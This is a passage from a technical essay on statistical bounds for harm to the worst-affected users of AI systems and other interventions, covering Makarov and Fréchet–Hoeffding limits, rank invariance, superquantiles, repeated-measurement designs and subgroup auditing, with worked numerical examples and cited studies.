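When outcomes in the two arms of a trial have equal variances, the variance of individual effects can be anything from zero to four times the variance in one arm. Galanter, Carone and colleagues (2022) explain in *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed* that some clinical researchers have therefore been wrong to conclude from similar variances that a treatment affects everyone about equally. In the earlier example of bad days per month, both lists of outcomes had a variance of 8.25, so the variance of the effects could have been as high as 33. It was 0 under hypothesis 1 and 9 under hypothesis 2.

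Unequal variances are a little more informative. *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* (2016) reports Raudenbush and Bloom's result that if outcomes vary less with the treatment than without it, the effect must be negatively correlated with the outcome without treatment. An AI system that reduced variance in this way would tend to help people more, or harm them less, the worse they would have fared without it. The result does not show how large the exceptions are.

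When outcomes have a limited range, ρ = −1 may be impossible, and Galanter and colleagues give tighter limits for such cases. Suppose 2% of users suffer a yes-or-no harm with the system and 1% without it. Setting ρ = −1 gives the effect a standard deviation of 0.24. But at most 3% of users can have different outcomes in the two conditions, so the true standard deviation is at most 0.17.

Kallus's case study has a yes-or-no outcome, whether a jobseeker found work within six months. He varied ρ from −1 to 1. The ceiling at ρ = −1 is valid but more cautious than necessary. About a quarter of jobseekers found work under each programme, and if that rate had been the same for everyone, ρ could not have been below about −1/3. At ρ = 1 the ceiling was very close to the floor. When the two standard deviations are nearly equal, assuming ρ = 1 is almost the same as assuming that the effect is the same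 for everyone in a group, so this result isn't evidence that effects were uniform.

### Choosing a value for ρ

Bodik, Huang and Yu (2025), in *Cross-World Assumption and Refining Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects*, argue that a positive ρ is often a reasonable default. Their example is a trial of a blood pressure drug. Genes, stiff arteries and long-term habits affect a patient's blood pressure with or without the drug, so patients with high readings in one condition would tend to have high readings in the other. They consider even ρ > 0.5 reasonable in similar settings.

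Their simple model divides the unexplained part of each outcome into a shared factor and a part specific to each condition. If the shared factor has variance V and is unrelated to the specific parts, which are also unrelated to each other, then:

ρ = V/(SD(Y(1) | X) × SD(Y(0) | X))

In the company, ρ would be 0.5 if a shared factor such as general speed at work accounted for 3 of the 9 units of variance with the assistant and 3 of the 4 without it. *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* shows that if ρ is not negative, the variance of the effect is at most the sum of the two variances. That assumption alone would lower the company's ceiling from 15.2 hours to 11.3.

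The argument is weaker when a system changes which abilities matter. An expert who works fast alone may be slow with an assistant that interrupts, while a beginner who struggles alone may do well with it. Bodik and colleagues acknowledge that such interactions can weaken or reverse the correlation, so a positive ρ is least certain for the systems that change people's work the most.

Extra data on some of the users can give a lower limit on ρ. Suppose a representative sample of employees in each occupation took a skills test before the experiment. The test scores explain half of the variance in hours both with the assistant and without it, and the two sets of predicted hours are perfectly correlated. The predictable parts then have a covariance of 3. The unexplained parts have variances of 4.5 and 2, so their covariance can't be below −√(4.5 × 2) = −3. The total covariance is therefore at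 least zero, and so is ρ. If the auditor also assumes that the unexplained parts are not negatively correlated, ρ is at least 3/6 = 0.5 and the ceiling is 8.9 hours. The limit is weak if the extra data predict outcomes poorly.

Bodik and colleagues recommend reporting results for a range of plausible values of ρ. If an audit did this, a reader who doubted that the correlation was positive could look up the ceiling at ρ = 0 or −1.

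### Measuring the same people more than once

Another option is to give each person both conditions several times, which medical researchers call a repeated-period crossover trial. An employee might have the assistant in weeks 1 and 3 but not in weeks 2 and 4. The difference within each pair of weeks combines the assistant's lasting effect on that employee with ordinary variation between weeks. If that variation is independent from one pair to the next, the covariance between the two differences, taken across employees in the same occupation, equals the variance of the lasting effects.

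If each difference has a variance of 25 and the covariance is 4, the lasting effects have a standard deviation of 2 hours, not 5. The ceiling for the worst-affected tenth is then about 7.3 hours, provided harm means the lasting effect and not the effect in a particular week. *Response heterogeneity*, an article on psychiatry and chronic pain, says these trials are rare because they are often too long, expensive or unethical. They also require the effect of one period to wear off before the next begins. That may be reasonable to assume for a drug, but employees who have learned a method from an assistant, or lost the habit of working without one, don't return to their original state when the company switches the assistant off.

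Repetition is easier to use for yes-or-no harms that can recur, because the company's ordinary records already cover many months. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, imagine a dataset that records whether each of a million people had flu in each of five years. Five years are too few to estimate any one person's risk well, but the million records reveal a lot about how risk varies across the population. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) traces the problem to Frederic Lord's work on psychological tests in the 1960s, in which each person has an unknown probability of answering a question correctly.

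Suppose 1% of users suffer a harm each month and 0.1% suffer it in both of two months. Assume that each user's latent risk R is the same in both months and that, given this risk, the two months' outcomes are independent. A user's chance of being harmed twice is then R², so the average of R² is 0.001. The variance of R is 0.001 − 0.01² = 0.0009, and its standard deviation is 0.03, or 3 percentage points. If everyone had the same risk, only 0.01% of users would be harmed in both months.

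The single-group formula now puts the ceiling for the riskiest 5% of users at 1% + 3% × √(0.95/0.05), or about 14%, compared with 1%/0.05 = 20% from the monthly rate alone. The second month's data lower the ceiling more for smaller groups. For the riskiest 1% of users, it falls from 100% to about 31%. For the riskiest tenth, it stays at 10%, because the data are consistent with a population in which a tenth of users have a 10% risk and the rest have none.

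The same records raise the floor if we treat whether a user was harmed in the first month as a recorded characteristic. Of the 1% of users harmed that month, a tenth were harmed again in the second, so their average risk is 10%. The average for the other 99% is about 0.9%. The floor for the riskiest 5% is therefore (1 × 10% + 4 × 0.9%)/5, or about 2.7%, compared with 1% from the monthly rate alone. Two months of data narrow the range from 1–20% to 2.7–14%.

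More months of data would narrow it further. Tian and colleagues proved that t observations per person determine only the averages of R, R² and so on up to R^t. Two months therefore determine the mean and variance of latent risk but not the rest of its distribution, however many users the company has.

If the assumption of independence fails, the ceiling can be too high or too low. When one episode of harm lasts from the end of one month into the next, the records count it twice, which makes risk look more concentrated than it is and the ceiling too high. A ceiling that is too low is more dangerous, and it can result when harmed users leave. Suppose half of those harmed in the first month quit before the second, and the company counts them as unharmed from then on. The share harmed in both months falls to 0.05%. Even if the auditor has the correct monthly rate of 1%, the estimated standard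 deviation falls to 2% and the ceiling for the riskiest 5% to under 10%, although their true average risk could be 14%. Risk that changes from month to month has a similar effect, because someone at risk for only one month is unlikely to be harmed in both.

OpenAI's 2025 figures included weekly rates of distress but not the share of users who showed signs of it in two different weeks. The weekly rate for suicidal planning or intent was 0.15%, so the average weekly risk among the riskiest 1% of users could be up to 15%. If 0.003% of users showed such signs in both of two weeks several months apart, and the assumptions above held, the ceiling would fall to about 5.4%. OpenAI could publish that share without identifying anyone.

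## What more can an experiment reveal?

A randomised experiment reveals more than averages. If a random half of the users get the system, their outcomes show how Y(1) is distributed across the whole population, and the other half's outcomes show the same for Y(0). With both distributions, an auditor can often raise the lower bound on the harm to the worst-affected users, and can also set an upper bound without assuming how much users differ. But the experiment can't show how one person's outcomes with and without the system are related, because the two halves are samples of different people, as Fan and Park (2009) explain in *Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference*.

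### Limits on any pairing

Suppose 10% of people would suffer a bad outcome without the system and 8% would suffer it with the system. Then between 82% and 90% would avoid it either way. The share is 82% if nobody would suffer it in both conditions, and 90% if everyone who would suffer it with the system would also suffer it without.

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding limits, and they apply to any outcome. Let F₁(a) be the share of people whose outcome with the system is at most a, and F₀(b) the share whose outcome without it is at most b. The share for whom both are true has these limits:

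max(F₁(a) + F₀(b) − 1, 0) ≤ P(Y(1) ≤ a and Y(0) ≤ b) ≤ min(F₁(a), F₀(b))

The people made worse off are those who avoid the bad outcome without the system but suffer it with the system. Their share is 90% minus the share who avoid it either way, so it is between 0% and 8%. If their share is 0%, the system rescued 2% of people and hurt nobody. If it is 8%, the system rescued all 10% who would have suffered the outcome without it and hurt a different 8%.

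Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out the range when the auditor also has separate rates for recorded groups. Let p₀(X) and p₁(X) be a group's rates of the bad outcome without and with the system, and let w be the share of all users made worse off. In terms of harm, his result is:

E[max(p₁(X) − p₀(X), 0)] ≤ w ≤ E[min(p₁(X), 1 − p₀(X))]

Suppose half of the users are younger and half are older, and both groups start at 10%:

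| Users | Rate without the system | Rate with it | Fewest made worse off | Most made worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 10% | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| Older | 10% | 12% | 2% | 12% |
| Everyone | 10% | 8% | 1% | 8% |

The overall rates alone were consistent with the system hurting nobody. The group rates show that it made at least 2% of older users worse off, and so at least 1% of all users. The upper limit stays at 8%. Grouping can lower it only if p₀ and p₁ add up to more than 100% in some groups and less in others, which doesn't happen with rare harms. Kallus proves that both limits are the tightest the data allow.

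The two limits coincide only if, in every group, at least one of the two conditions gives everyone the same outcome. This holds for harms that cannot occur without the system. In the earlier lending example, which counted only defaults, the share whom lending would make worse off is the share who would default.

Kallus applied the method to the French job-search experiment, comparing standard benefits, public counselling and private counselling. The overall rates alone gave a lower limit of zero on the share of people made worse off by switching from standard benefits to either kind of counselling, or from private to public counselling. When he also used the jobseekers' characteristics, the limit was above zero for all three switches, even after allowing for sampling error. Switching from private to public counselling must therefore have made some people worse off, even though it slightly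 improved employment on average.

Nobody can identify those people individually, but Kallus suggests looking first at the groups whose average outcome got worse. If the operator in the example above offered the system only to younger users, the share made worse off would fall from 1–8% to 0–2%. Some people could still be left with the worse option. Up to 2% of all users could be younger people whom the system hurts, and up to another 5% could be older people whom it would have rescued.

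### From the share made worse off to the superquantile

When the outcome is yes-or-no, a person's effect harm H is 1 if the system hurt them, −1 if it rescued them and 0 otherwise. Let m be the average harm, p₁ − p₀. Kallus shows that w and m are then enough to calculate every superquantile. Converted to harm, the formula is:

S_α(H) = min(1, w/α, (1 + m)/α − 1)

If α is no larger than w, everyone in the worst-affected share was made worse off, and the average is 1. A larger share also includes unaffected people, so the average is w/α. Once the share must include people the system rescued, the last term is the smallest. At α = 1, that term equals m, the average over everyone.

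Kallus's formula has a sign error in its last term, in both the preprint and the conference version. The formula has 1 − (ATE − 1)/α, where ATE is his notation for the average benefit, but his proof leads to 1 − (1 − ATE)/α. With an average benefit of 0.02 and α = 1, the printed version gives 1.98, although nobody can gain more than 1.

For the younger and older users, w is between 0.01 and 0.08 and m is −0.02. The table compares the resulting range with the floor from group averages alone:

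| Worst-affected share | Floor from group averages | Floor for a yes-or-no outcome | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 100% | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

The floor for the worst-affected tenth is five times as high as before because each user either suffers the bad outcome or doesn't, so an average harm of 0.02 among older users means that at least 2% of them were harmed. If H instead measured a change in latent risk, every older user's risk could have risen by two percentage points, and the lower floor would be the right one. The ceiling of 0.8 is also new, since group averages alone don't give one.

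### If the system never harms anyone

Many evaluations assume that an intervention either helps a person or does nothing, an assumption economists call monotone treatment response. In *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, Kallus and Zhou (2019) call people whom an intervention helps "responders" and people whom it hurts "anti-responders". The average benefit is the share of responders minus the share of anti-responders. Under the monotone assumption, there are no anti-responders, so the average benefit equals the share of responders. The fall from 10% to 4% among younger users would then mean that the system rescued exactly 6% of them.

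Kallus and Zhou use the assumption that nobody is harmed to check whether a targeting rule reaches the people who would benefit, and whether it does so equally well in different demographic groups. Suppose half of the younger users use the service daily and the other half use it occasionally. The system would cut the rate of bad outcomes from 13% to 4% among daily users and from 7% to 4% among occasional users. If it harms nobody, it would help 9% of daily users and 3% of occasional users. A rule that offered the system only to daily users would then reach three-quarters of the younger users who would benefit.

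The older users' results disprove the assumption of monotone response. Their rate rose from 10% to 12%, so the share of responders would have to be −2%. A single group that does worse on average is enough to disprove the assumption, provided the difference is too large to be chance. Kallus and Zhou describe monotone response as untestable, which is true only in the sense that no experiment can confirm it. The younger users' results, for example, fit both a system that hurt none of them and one that hurt 4%.

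Kallus and Zhou consider the assumption reasonable for interventions that give people something extra, such as job training. The French counselling programmes offered this kind of help, but the positive lower limits in Kallus's later paper contradict the assumption for those programmes. The assumption is even harder to defend for an AI system that can give wrong advice.

An auditor who doubts the assumption can relax it gradually. Kallus and Zhou set a maximum for the share of anti-responders and calculate the range of possible results. If the system hurts up to 3% of daily users and up to 3% of occasional users, responders make up 9–12% of daily users and 3–6% of occasional users. The rule then reaches between 60% and 80% of the younger users whom the system would help.

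### Harms of different sizes

For outcomes such as hours lost or bad days per month, the share made worse off has limits that go back to a question posed by the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov: if the distributions of two quantities are known, what can be said about the distribution of their sum? G. D. Makarov and Ludger Rüschendorf solved it independently in the early 1980s. Fan and Park applied the answer to experiments, where the quantity of interest is a difference. For the share of people made worse off, the Makarov bounds are:

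max over t of [F₀(t) − F₁(t)] ≤ P(Y(1) > Y(0)) ≤ 1 − max over t of [F₁(t) − P(Y(0) < t)]

For any threshold t, people who would be at or below t without the system but are above it with the system have been made worse off. By the Fréchet–Hoeffding limits, they make up at least F₀(t) − F₁(t) of the population. The lower bound is the largest value of this difference across all thresholds. The upper bound applies similar reasoning to people who are at or below t with the system and would be at or above t without it, none of whom were made worse off.

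In the earlier example of ten users, the numbers of bad days per month were 1 to 10 without the system and 0 to 9 with it. The lower bound on the share of users hurt is zero, because everyone may have had one fewer bad day. The upper bound is 80%, which occurs if the users who would have had 1 to 8 bad days each have one more, while the users who would have had 9 and 10 drop to 0 and 1.

Auditors who use these bounds should check which version their software calculates. Fan and Park's formulas are for continuous outcomes. Zhang and Richardson (2024), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, show that the upper bound is not sharp for discrete outcomes, such as counts. The sharp bound subtracts P(Y(0) < t), whereas the continuous version subtracts P(Y(0) ≤ t). For the ten users, the continuous version gives 90% instead of 80%. For the yes-or-no harm that fell from 10%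 to 8%, it gives 98% instead of 8%. Both 90% and 98% are valid upper bounds, but 98% would make an informative experiment look useless.

The same method gives limits on the share of people harmed by at least a given amount. At most 80% of the ten users have one or more extra bad days, at most 40% have five or more, and at most 10% have eight. Each limit can be reached on its own, but they can't all be reached at once. If they were, the eight people made worse off would have 36 extra bad days between them. Because the group as a whole has ten fewer bad days, the other two users would need to have 46 fewer between them, which is impossible because nobody had more than ten to begin with. *Sharp Bounds in the Latent Index Selection Model* (2020) explains that the known bounds are sharp at each size of effect but not for the distribution as a whole, and it described the exact set of possible distributions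 as an open problem.

### Rank invariance and rank reversal

Superquantiles are easier to bound, because two simple pairings give their lowest and highest possible values. Under rank invariance, people ranked from worst off to best off are in the same order with the system as without it. Under rank reversal, that order is reversed, so the person who would be worst off without the system is best off with it.

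A swap between two people shows why rank invariance and rank reversal are the extremes. Suppose that without the system Ann would have two bad days and Ben six, and that with it one of them would have three and the other five. If they keep their order, Ann has one more bad day and Ben one fewer. If they swap places, Ann has three more and Ben three fewer. The total is the same either way, but the effects are further apart after the swap. A series of such swaps can turn any pairing into rank reversal, and each swap either spreads the effects out or leaves them unchanged. Fan and Park state the general result as a ranking by second-order stochastic dominance. This ranking implies that any risk measure that rises with spread is lowest under rank invariance and highest under rank reversal.

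The highest possible superquantile has a simple formula:

S_α(H) ≤ S_α(Y(1)) − L_α(Y(0))

Here L_α(Y(0)) is the average outcome among the best-off share α without the system. In the worst case, the people who would have been best off without it are the ones who end up worst off with it. For the ten users, the range is:

| Worst-affected share | Rank invariance | Rank reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 8 |
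| 20% | −1 | 7 |
| 50% | −1 | 4 |
| 100% | −1 | −1 |

An auditor who treated the Makarov limits as a single distribution would calculate a ceiling of 6 extra bad days for the worst-affected half, when the true ceiling is 4. But rank reversal makes four of the ten users worse off, and the Makarov limit is eight, so rank reversal doesn't give the highest share of people harmed.

If outcomes are available for each recorded group, the auditor can apply both pairings within every group and then combine the groups. Suppose that in the experiment at the company with four occupations, hours were normally distributed in each occupation, with a standard deviation of 3 with the assistant and 2 without it. Rank invariance within occupations raises the floor for the worst-affected tenth from 4 hours to about 4.6, because hours are more spread out with the assistant and so it can't have had the same effect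 on everyone in an occupation. Rank reversal gives a ceiling of about 9.3 hours, well below the variance ceiling of 15.2, which used only the standard deviations.

Researchers often assume rank invariance because it turns a range of possible answers into a single one. In an audit of harm, that answer is the least harm to the worst-affected users that the data allow, so an auditor who assumes rank invariance reports a lower bound as if it were the actual harm.

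### How much the assumption contributes

A large experiment in Mexico City, which didn't involve AI, shows how much assuming rank invariance can change a conclusion. In *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing*, DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues (2026) studied about 4,500 pawnshop clients who had left valuables, typically gold, as security for a loan. Under the usual contract, borrowers could repay whenever they liked within the term but lost the security if they defaulted. The alternative contract had three monthly instalments, with a small fee for paying late. Requiring instalments cut borrowers' financial costs by 19% on average, yet only 11% of those offered a choice chose instalments.

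To find out how many borrowers gained, DiTraglia and colleagues applied Fan and Park's bounds to costs as a percentage of the loan. They estimate that between 4% and 72% of borrowers did not save money with the instalment contract, so at least 28% did. (They describe the first group as having higher costs, but their formula also includes borrowers whose costs were unchanged.) These bounds require no assumption about what each borrower would have paid under the other contract. Assuming rank invariance, about 90% of borrowers saved money.

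Most of the difference between "at least a quarter gained" and "nearly everyone gained" thus comes from assuming rank invariance. That assumption might be roughly right if careful borrowers do well under any contract. It would fail if, say, instalments helped forgetful borrowers but pushed people with irregular incomes into default. The 10% who don't gain under rank invariance are more than the minimum of 4%, so this is another case in which rank invariance does not give an extreme value for the share harmed.

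DiTraglia and colleagues also used a machine-learning method called a causal forest to predict average savings from borrowers' survey answers. Among people who would not choose instalments, only 1% had a predicted average loss. This is evidence that few identifiable groups lose. DiTraglia and colleagues caution that it doesn't mean 99% of individuals gain, because people with the same survey answers can still respond differently.

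### People who would have done badly anyway

Although an experiment can't identify the worst-affected people, it can establish quite a lot about people who would have been badly off without the system. Kaji and Cao (2025), in *Assessing Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects*, define groups by where people would rank without the treatment and derive sharp bounds on each group's average effect. For the share b who would be worst off without the system, the bounds in terms of harm are:

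L_b(Y(1)) − S_b(Y(0)) ≤ average harm ≤ S_b(Y(1)) − S_b(Y(0))

The average outcome without the system is known for the people who would fare worst without it, because it is S_b(Y(0)) by definition. With the system, they are at worst still the worst-off share and at best the best-off share. The upper bound, a difference between two superquantiles, is therefore a guarantee for these people, but not for the people the system harms most.

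In the example of bad days, the two users who would have been worst off without the system would have averaged 9.5 bad days. With it, any two users average at most 8.5, so these two must have had at least one fewer bad day each, on average. But for the two users who would have been best off, the average number of bad days could have fallen by as much as one or risen by as much as seven. If the system did serious harm, the people harmed would otherwise have been fairly well off.

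Kaji and Cao applied the bounds to an experiment with small loans in rural Ethiopia. Assigning people access to loans raised the value of their livestock by 227 birr on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −12 to 470, so the effect could have been zero. The evidence was clearer for poorer people. The lower bound on the average gain was significantly above zero for the 30% who would otherwise have owned the least livestock, and also for the bottom 90%. Kaji and Cao suggest that the overall average was imprecise because the richest owners' holdings varied so much.

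They also derive bounds on the shares of winners and losers within each part of the distribution. Among the five users who would have had 1 to 5 bad days, anywhere from none to all could be worse off. Among the five who would have had 6 to 10, at most three could be worse off, because nobody has more than nine bad days with the system.

In practice these bounds can be wide. When Connecticut replaced its welfare programme in the 1990s, some people were expected to work more and others less. Kaji and Cao found that a year after the change, at least 13% of people in the lower 55% of the earnings distribution earned more than they would have under the old programme. They could not show that anyone earned less until they restricted the pairing with an assumption from economic theory, that anyone who didn't work under the new programme would not have worked under the old one either. Under that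 assumption, at least 12% of those who would have earned over $4,500 in the quarter must have worked less.

### Harm through separate paths

A system can affect the same person in several ways at once. An AI tutor may explain a subject well but also lead students to practise less. In *Path-specific harm decomposition*, Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) divide harm into a direct part and an indirect part that works through an intermediate factor, or mediator. Their examples are medical, such as a cancer drug that treats the tumour but has toxic side effects.

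The method compares three outcomes for each student: without the tutor, with the tutor, and with the tutor but with practice held at the amount they would do without it. A student suffers direct harm if the tutor would make their result worse even with practice unchanged. They suffer indirect harm if, given the tutor, the change in practice makes their result worse.

The shares harmed directly and indirectly don't add up to the share harmed overall. In an example from Yan and colleagues, the direct effect harms half of the population and helps the other half, while the indirect effect does the reverse. Everyone ends up where they would have been without the treatment, so no one is harmed overall even though each path harms 50%.

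For each comparison, the auditor knows at most the two distributions and not the pairing, so Yan and colleagues use Makarov bounds. Suppose 10% of students would fail an exam without the tutor, 8% fail with it, and an estimated 5% would fail with the tutor if they practised as much as before. Applying the yes-or-no limits to each pair of rates gives:

| Comparison | Failure rates | Share made worse off |
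|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10% to 5% | 0–5% |
| Indirect | 5% to 8% | 3–8% |
| Total | 10% to 8% | 0–8% |

The tutor may not have made anyone worse off overall. But at least 3% of students fail because they practised less, and would have passed with the tutor if they had kept practising. A school could respond by requiring practice without the tutor, but it would have no reason to consider this if it saw only that the failure rate fell from 10% to 8%.

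The 5% is much harder to establish than the other two rates, because nobody in the experiment both has the tutor and is certain to practise exactly as much as they would have without it. Yan and colleagues therefore assume sequential ignorability, which has two parts. Who gets the tutor must be as good as random, which the experiment ensures. Among students with the same recorded characteristics and the same access to the tutor, how much they practise must also be unrelated to how well they would do at any given amount of practice. Randomising the tutor doesn't ensure this second part. If motivated students practise more and learn faster, the estimate of 5% is wrong, and so are the limits on direct and indirect harm. The limits on total harm don't depend on that estimate.

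## What if harms are recorded but group membership is not?

Sometimes an auditor has a record of every user's harm but doesn't know who belongs to which group. A dictation service can log how many words it gets wrong for each customer without knowing anyone's accent or first language. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) describes the same gap in lending and health insurance. US law generally bars lenders from collecting race or ethnicity from applicants for credit cards, car loans and student loans, and health plans lack these data for most of their members.

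Harm records without group membership contain only level harms, since nobody can log an effect harm. They put an upper limit on how badly any group of a given size can be faring. A second dataset, such as a census, can sometimes tighten that limit for a particular group.

### A limit that covers every group

As the reweighting description of the superquantile implied, any group that makes up at least a share α of users has an average harm of at most S_α(H). A direct proof takes a few lines. Pick any cutoff b. Each member's harm is at most b + max(H − b, 0), so the group's average is at most b plus the members' average excess over b. The members' total excess can't be larger than the total for all users. If the group's share of users is s, its average excess is therefore at most E[max(H − b, 0)]/s, and because s is at least α:

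group's average harm ≤ b + E[max(H − b, 0)]/α

This holds for every b, and the smallest value of the right-hand side is S_α(H).

Suppose the dictation service has 1,000 users. It gets 40% of words wrong for 50 of them, 20% for another 150 and 5% for the other 800, so the average error rate is 9%. The worst-served tenth is the 50 users at 40% and 50 of those at 20%, who average 30%. No group of 100 or more users can have a higher average, whether its members share an accent, a disability or some combination of traits that nobody has thought of. A group could consist of exactly those 100 people, so 30% is the lowest limit that holds for every such group.

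The limit can be much higher than any real group's average. If the log covers only a few days, some users will have high error rates by chance, which raises S_α(H) even if everyone's long-run rate is the same. For a yes-or-no harm, the limit is min(1, p/α), which can be calculated from the overall rate p without individual records.

### Worst prompts and worst-affected people

The earlier warning about confusing users with messages also applies to prompts, which many AI evaluations count. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) tested eleven language models from 2024 and 2025 on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three AI judges scored each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability. The main result for each model is its average risk score on the worst 5% of prompts, or about 45.

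The average score of the worst 5% of answers is a superquantile, so it limits the average score on any topic that makes up at least 5% of the prompts, but not the average harm to any group of people. Suppose 1,000 people each send a chatbot 100 prompts, and 5% of the answers are harmful. A harmful answer scores 1 and any other answer scores 0, so the worst 5% of answers average 1. The worst-affected 5% of people average 0.05 per answer if everyone gets five harmful answers, but 1 if 50 people get all of them.

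In both cases the figure for prompts is at least as high as the figure for people. The floor theorem guarantees this when the prompts are a fair sample of what people send and everyone sends the same number, because averaging each person's answers groups the answers. But researchers chose the SHARP prompts to probe for problems, and real users may send very different ones. The worst-affected users could fare better than the benchmark's tail, or worse if their conversations are unlike anything in the benchmark. Abhishek and colleagues state that SHARP does not estimate real-world harm rates or guarantee fairness across a population.

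They also argue that averages hide the worst behaviour, but their results support this only weakly. Ranking the eleven models by average risk gives the same order as ranking them by tail risk, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places. Two of the three judges were also among the models tested, and one of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had the lowest risk score.

### Groups that chosen characteristics can define

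The limit S_α(H) allows for a group made up of exactly the worst-served users, which is usually unrealistic. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) consider only groups that can be defined by characteristics Z chosen by the evaluator, such as age, income or prompt length. Their worst-case figure is S_α(h(Z)), where h(Z) is the average harm among people with the same Z.

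This is the floor from group averages, which is also an upper bound on the average harm of any group that can be defined using Z and contains at least a share α of users.

Suppose the dictation service knows its users' ages. The 200 users over sixty have an average error rate of 17%, and the other 800 average 7%:

| Group's share of users | Highest average for any group | Highest average for a group defined by age |
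|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 17% |
| 10% | 30% | 17% |
| 20% | 25% | 17% |
| 50% | 13% | 11% |
| 100% | 9% | 9% |

The limits in the last column are lower because averaging within each age band cancels out differences between people of the same age. They also cover some groups that the service can't identify. For example, if left-handed users make up at least 5% of users and have the same average error rate as others their age, their average can't be above 17%. But if second-language speakers have a higher average error rate than others their age, the limits in the last column don't apply to them, and a group of 100 such speakers could still average 30%.

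Adding characteristics to Z makes the limit apply to more groups, but it can also raise the limit, just as finer groups can raise the floor. If Z includes both the model's input and the correct answer, it determines the error completely, and the limit is S_α(H) again. Li and colleagues show the value of combining characteristics, using a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The model's errors varied much more across combinations of age and race than a breakdown by either one would suggest.

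The evaluator also has to choose α. For the warfarin data, Li and colleagues suggest basing α on the groups that matter. To cover patients aged fifty and over of every race, α should be the share of the smallest such group, which is 5%. Alternatively, the evaluator can set the highest acceptable average harm and find the smallest α that meets it, which Li and colleagues call a certificate of robustness. This certificate is the buffered share of the group averages. If the dictation service accepts an error rate of up to 15%, the certificate is 25%, so the average error rate is acceptable in any group defined by age that includes at least a quarter of the users, but may be higher than 15% in smaller groups.

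### Training a model without group labels

Developers can also train a model to keep such a limit low. The idea goes back to *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018). Developers usually train a model to minimise its average error, and a small group contributes little to that average. Hashimoto and colleagues instead minimised the worst average that could result from reweighting the data. The developer needs to know the smallest group's share, but not who belongs to it.

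Hashimoto and colleagues' limit is looser than the superquantile, which gives no user more than 1/α times their original weight. They allow any weights whose average squared distance from 1 is at most (1/α − 1)², or 81 for α = 10%. Putting all the weight on the 50 worst-served dictation users gives each a weight of 20. The average squared distance is then 19, so this weighting is allowed. The limit for a group of 10% is therefore 40%, compared with 30% from the superquantile. They chose this version because it was easy to optimise and worked better in their experiments than similar alternatives.

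They tested the method on autocomplete systems trained on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Paid workers copied tweets with the help of each system, then rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used 1,000 responses to simulate how the user base would change over time. For the minority dialect, the new method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of users who would stay from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for the majority dialect.

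The method can also protect the wrong people. If a few members of a group that does well on average have very large errors, training will concentrate on them instead of on a group whose members all have moderate errors. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that the minorities their method picks out may not match the groups known to suffer discrimination, and consider it unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or university admissions. Mislabelled data and sabotage can also look like a badly served minority.

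Training a model to reduce its tail loss can also distort its probabilities. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two possible outcomes whose true probabilities are 80% and 20%. At the cutoff used in the paper, the forecast that minimises the tail loss is about 61% and 39%. Overstating the unlikely outcome helps avoid large losses, but a user who reads the 39% as the real chance would be badly misled.

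### Combining two datasets

When the auditor is worried about one particular group, a second dataset may show where its members are. This kind of information lowered the limit in the earlier example of two countries. The service's records link harm to a characteristic such as district, and a census links group membership to the same characteristic. Neither source shows which individuals are both harmed and in the group.

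Let p(X) be the rate of a yes-or-no harm among users with characteristics X, and let a(X) be the group's share of those users. Applying the Fréchet–Hoeffding limits at each value of X, averaging over all users and dividing by the group's overall share α gives the limits on its rate of harm g:

E[max(0, p(X) + a(X) − 1)]/α ≤ g ≤ E[min(p(X), a(X))]/α

Take two districts with 1,000 users each:

| District | Harmed users | Group members | Most members who could be harmed |
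|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 (2%) | 100 (10%) | 20 |
| Second | 60 (6%) | 20 (2%) | 20 |
| Both | 80 (4%) | 120 (6%) | 40 |

At most 40 of the 120 members were harmed, so the group's harm rate can't be above 33%. Without the district data, all 80 harmed users could have been members, and the limit would be 67%. The district data lower the limit because the first district has few harmed users and the second has few members.

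The group's lowest possible harm rate is still zero, in which case the rate among everyone else was 4.3%. If 40 members were harmed, the rate among everyone else was 2.1%. The group's rate could therefore be anywhere from 4.3 percentage points below other users' rate to 31.2 points above it, so the auditor can't tell whether the group or other users fared worse.

Kallus and colleagues prove that every value in the range for this gap is consistent with the data. The gap has a single possible value only if, for every value of X, all users with that value have the same outcome or all belong to the same group. The range can still be narrow if X predicts either harm or group membership well. In a case study of warfarin dosing, genetic data predicted race well enough to make the range narrow. With several groups, the ranges depend on each other, since one harmed person can't count toward two groups.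 Kallus and colleagues use linear programming to find which combinations of gaps are possible.

They also tested the method on 14,903 US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which they knew the applicants' race. They set that information aside and linked race to approval through county, income or both. Every range contained the true gap between racial groups, but the ranges were wide and all included zero. Sampling error added little to their width, so a larger sample would hardly have narrowed them. When using income alone, they also tried assuming that people with similar incomes have similar patterns of race and approval, which narrowed the range only slightly.

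The second dataset must describe the same population as the first, or at least give the right group shares at each value of X. A census may do neither, because it counts residents rather than users. If the group makes up 2% of the second district's residents but 6% of the service's users there, as many as 60 members could be harmed in that district, rather than the 20 implied by the census. The group's highest possible harm rate is then 80/160 = 50%. An auditor who relied on the census would report an upper limit of 33%, which the true rate might exceed.

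### When a best guess replaces the label

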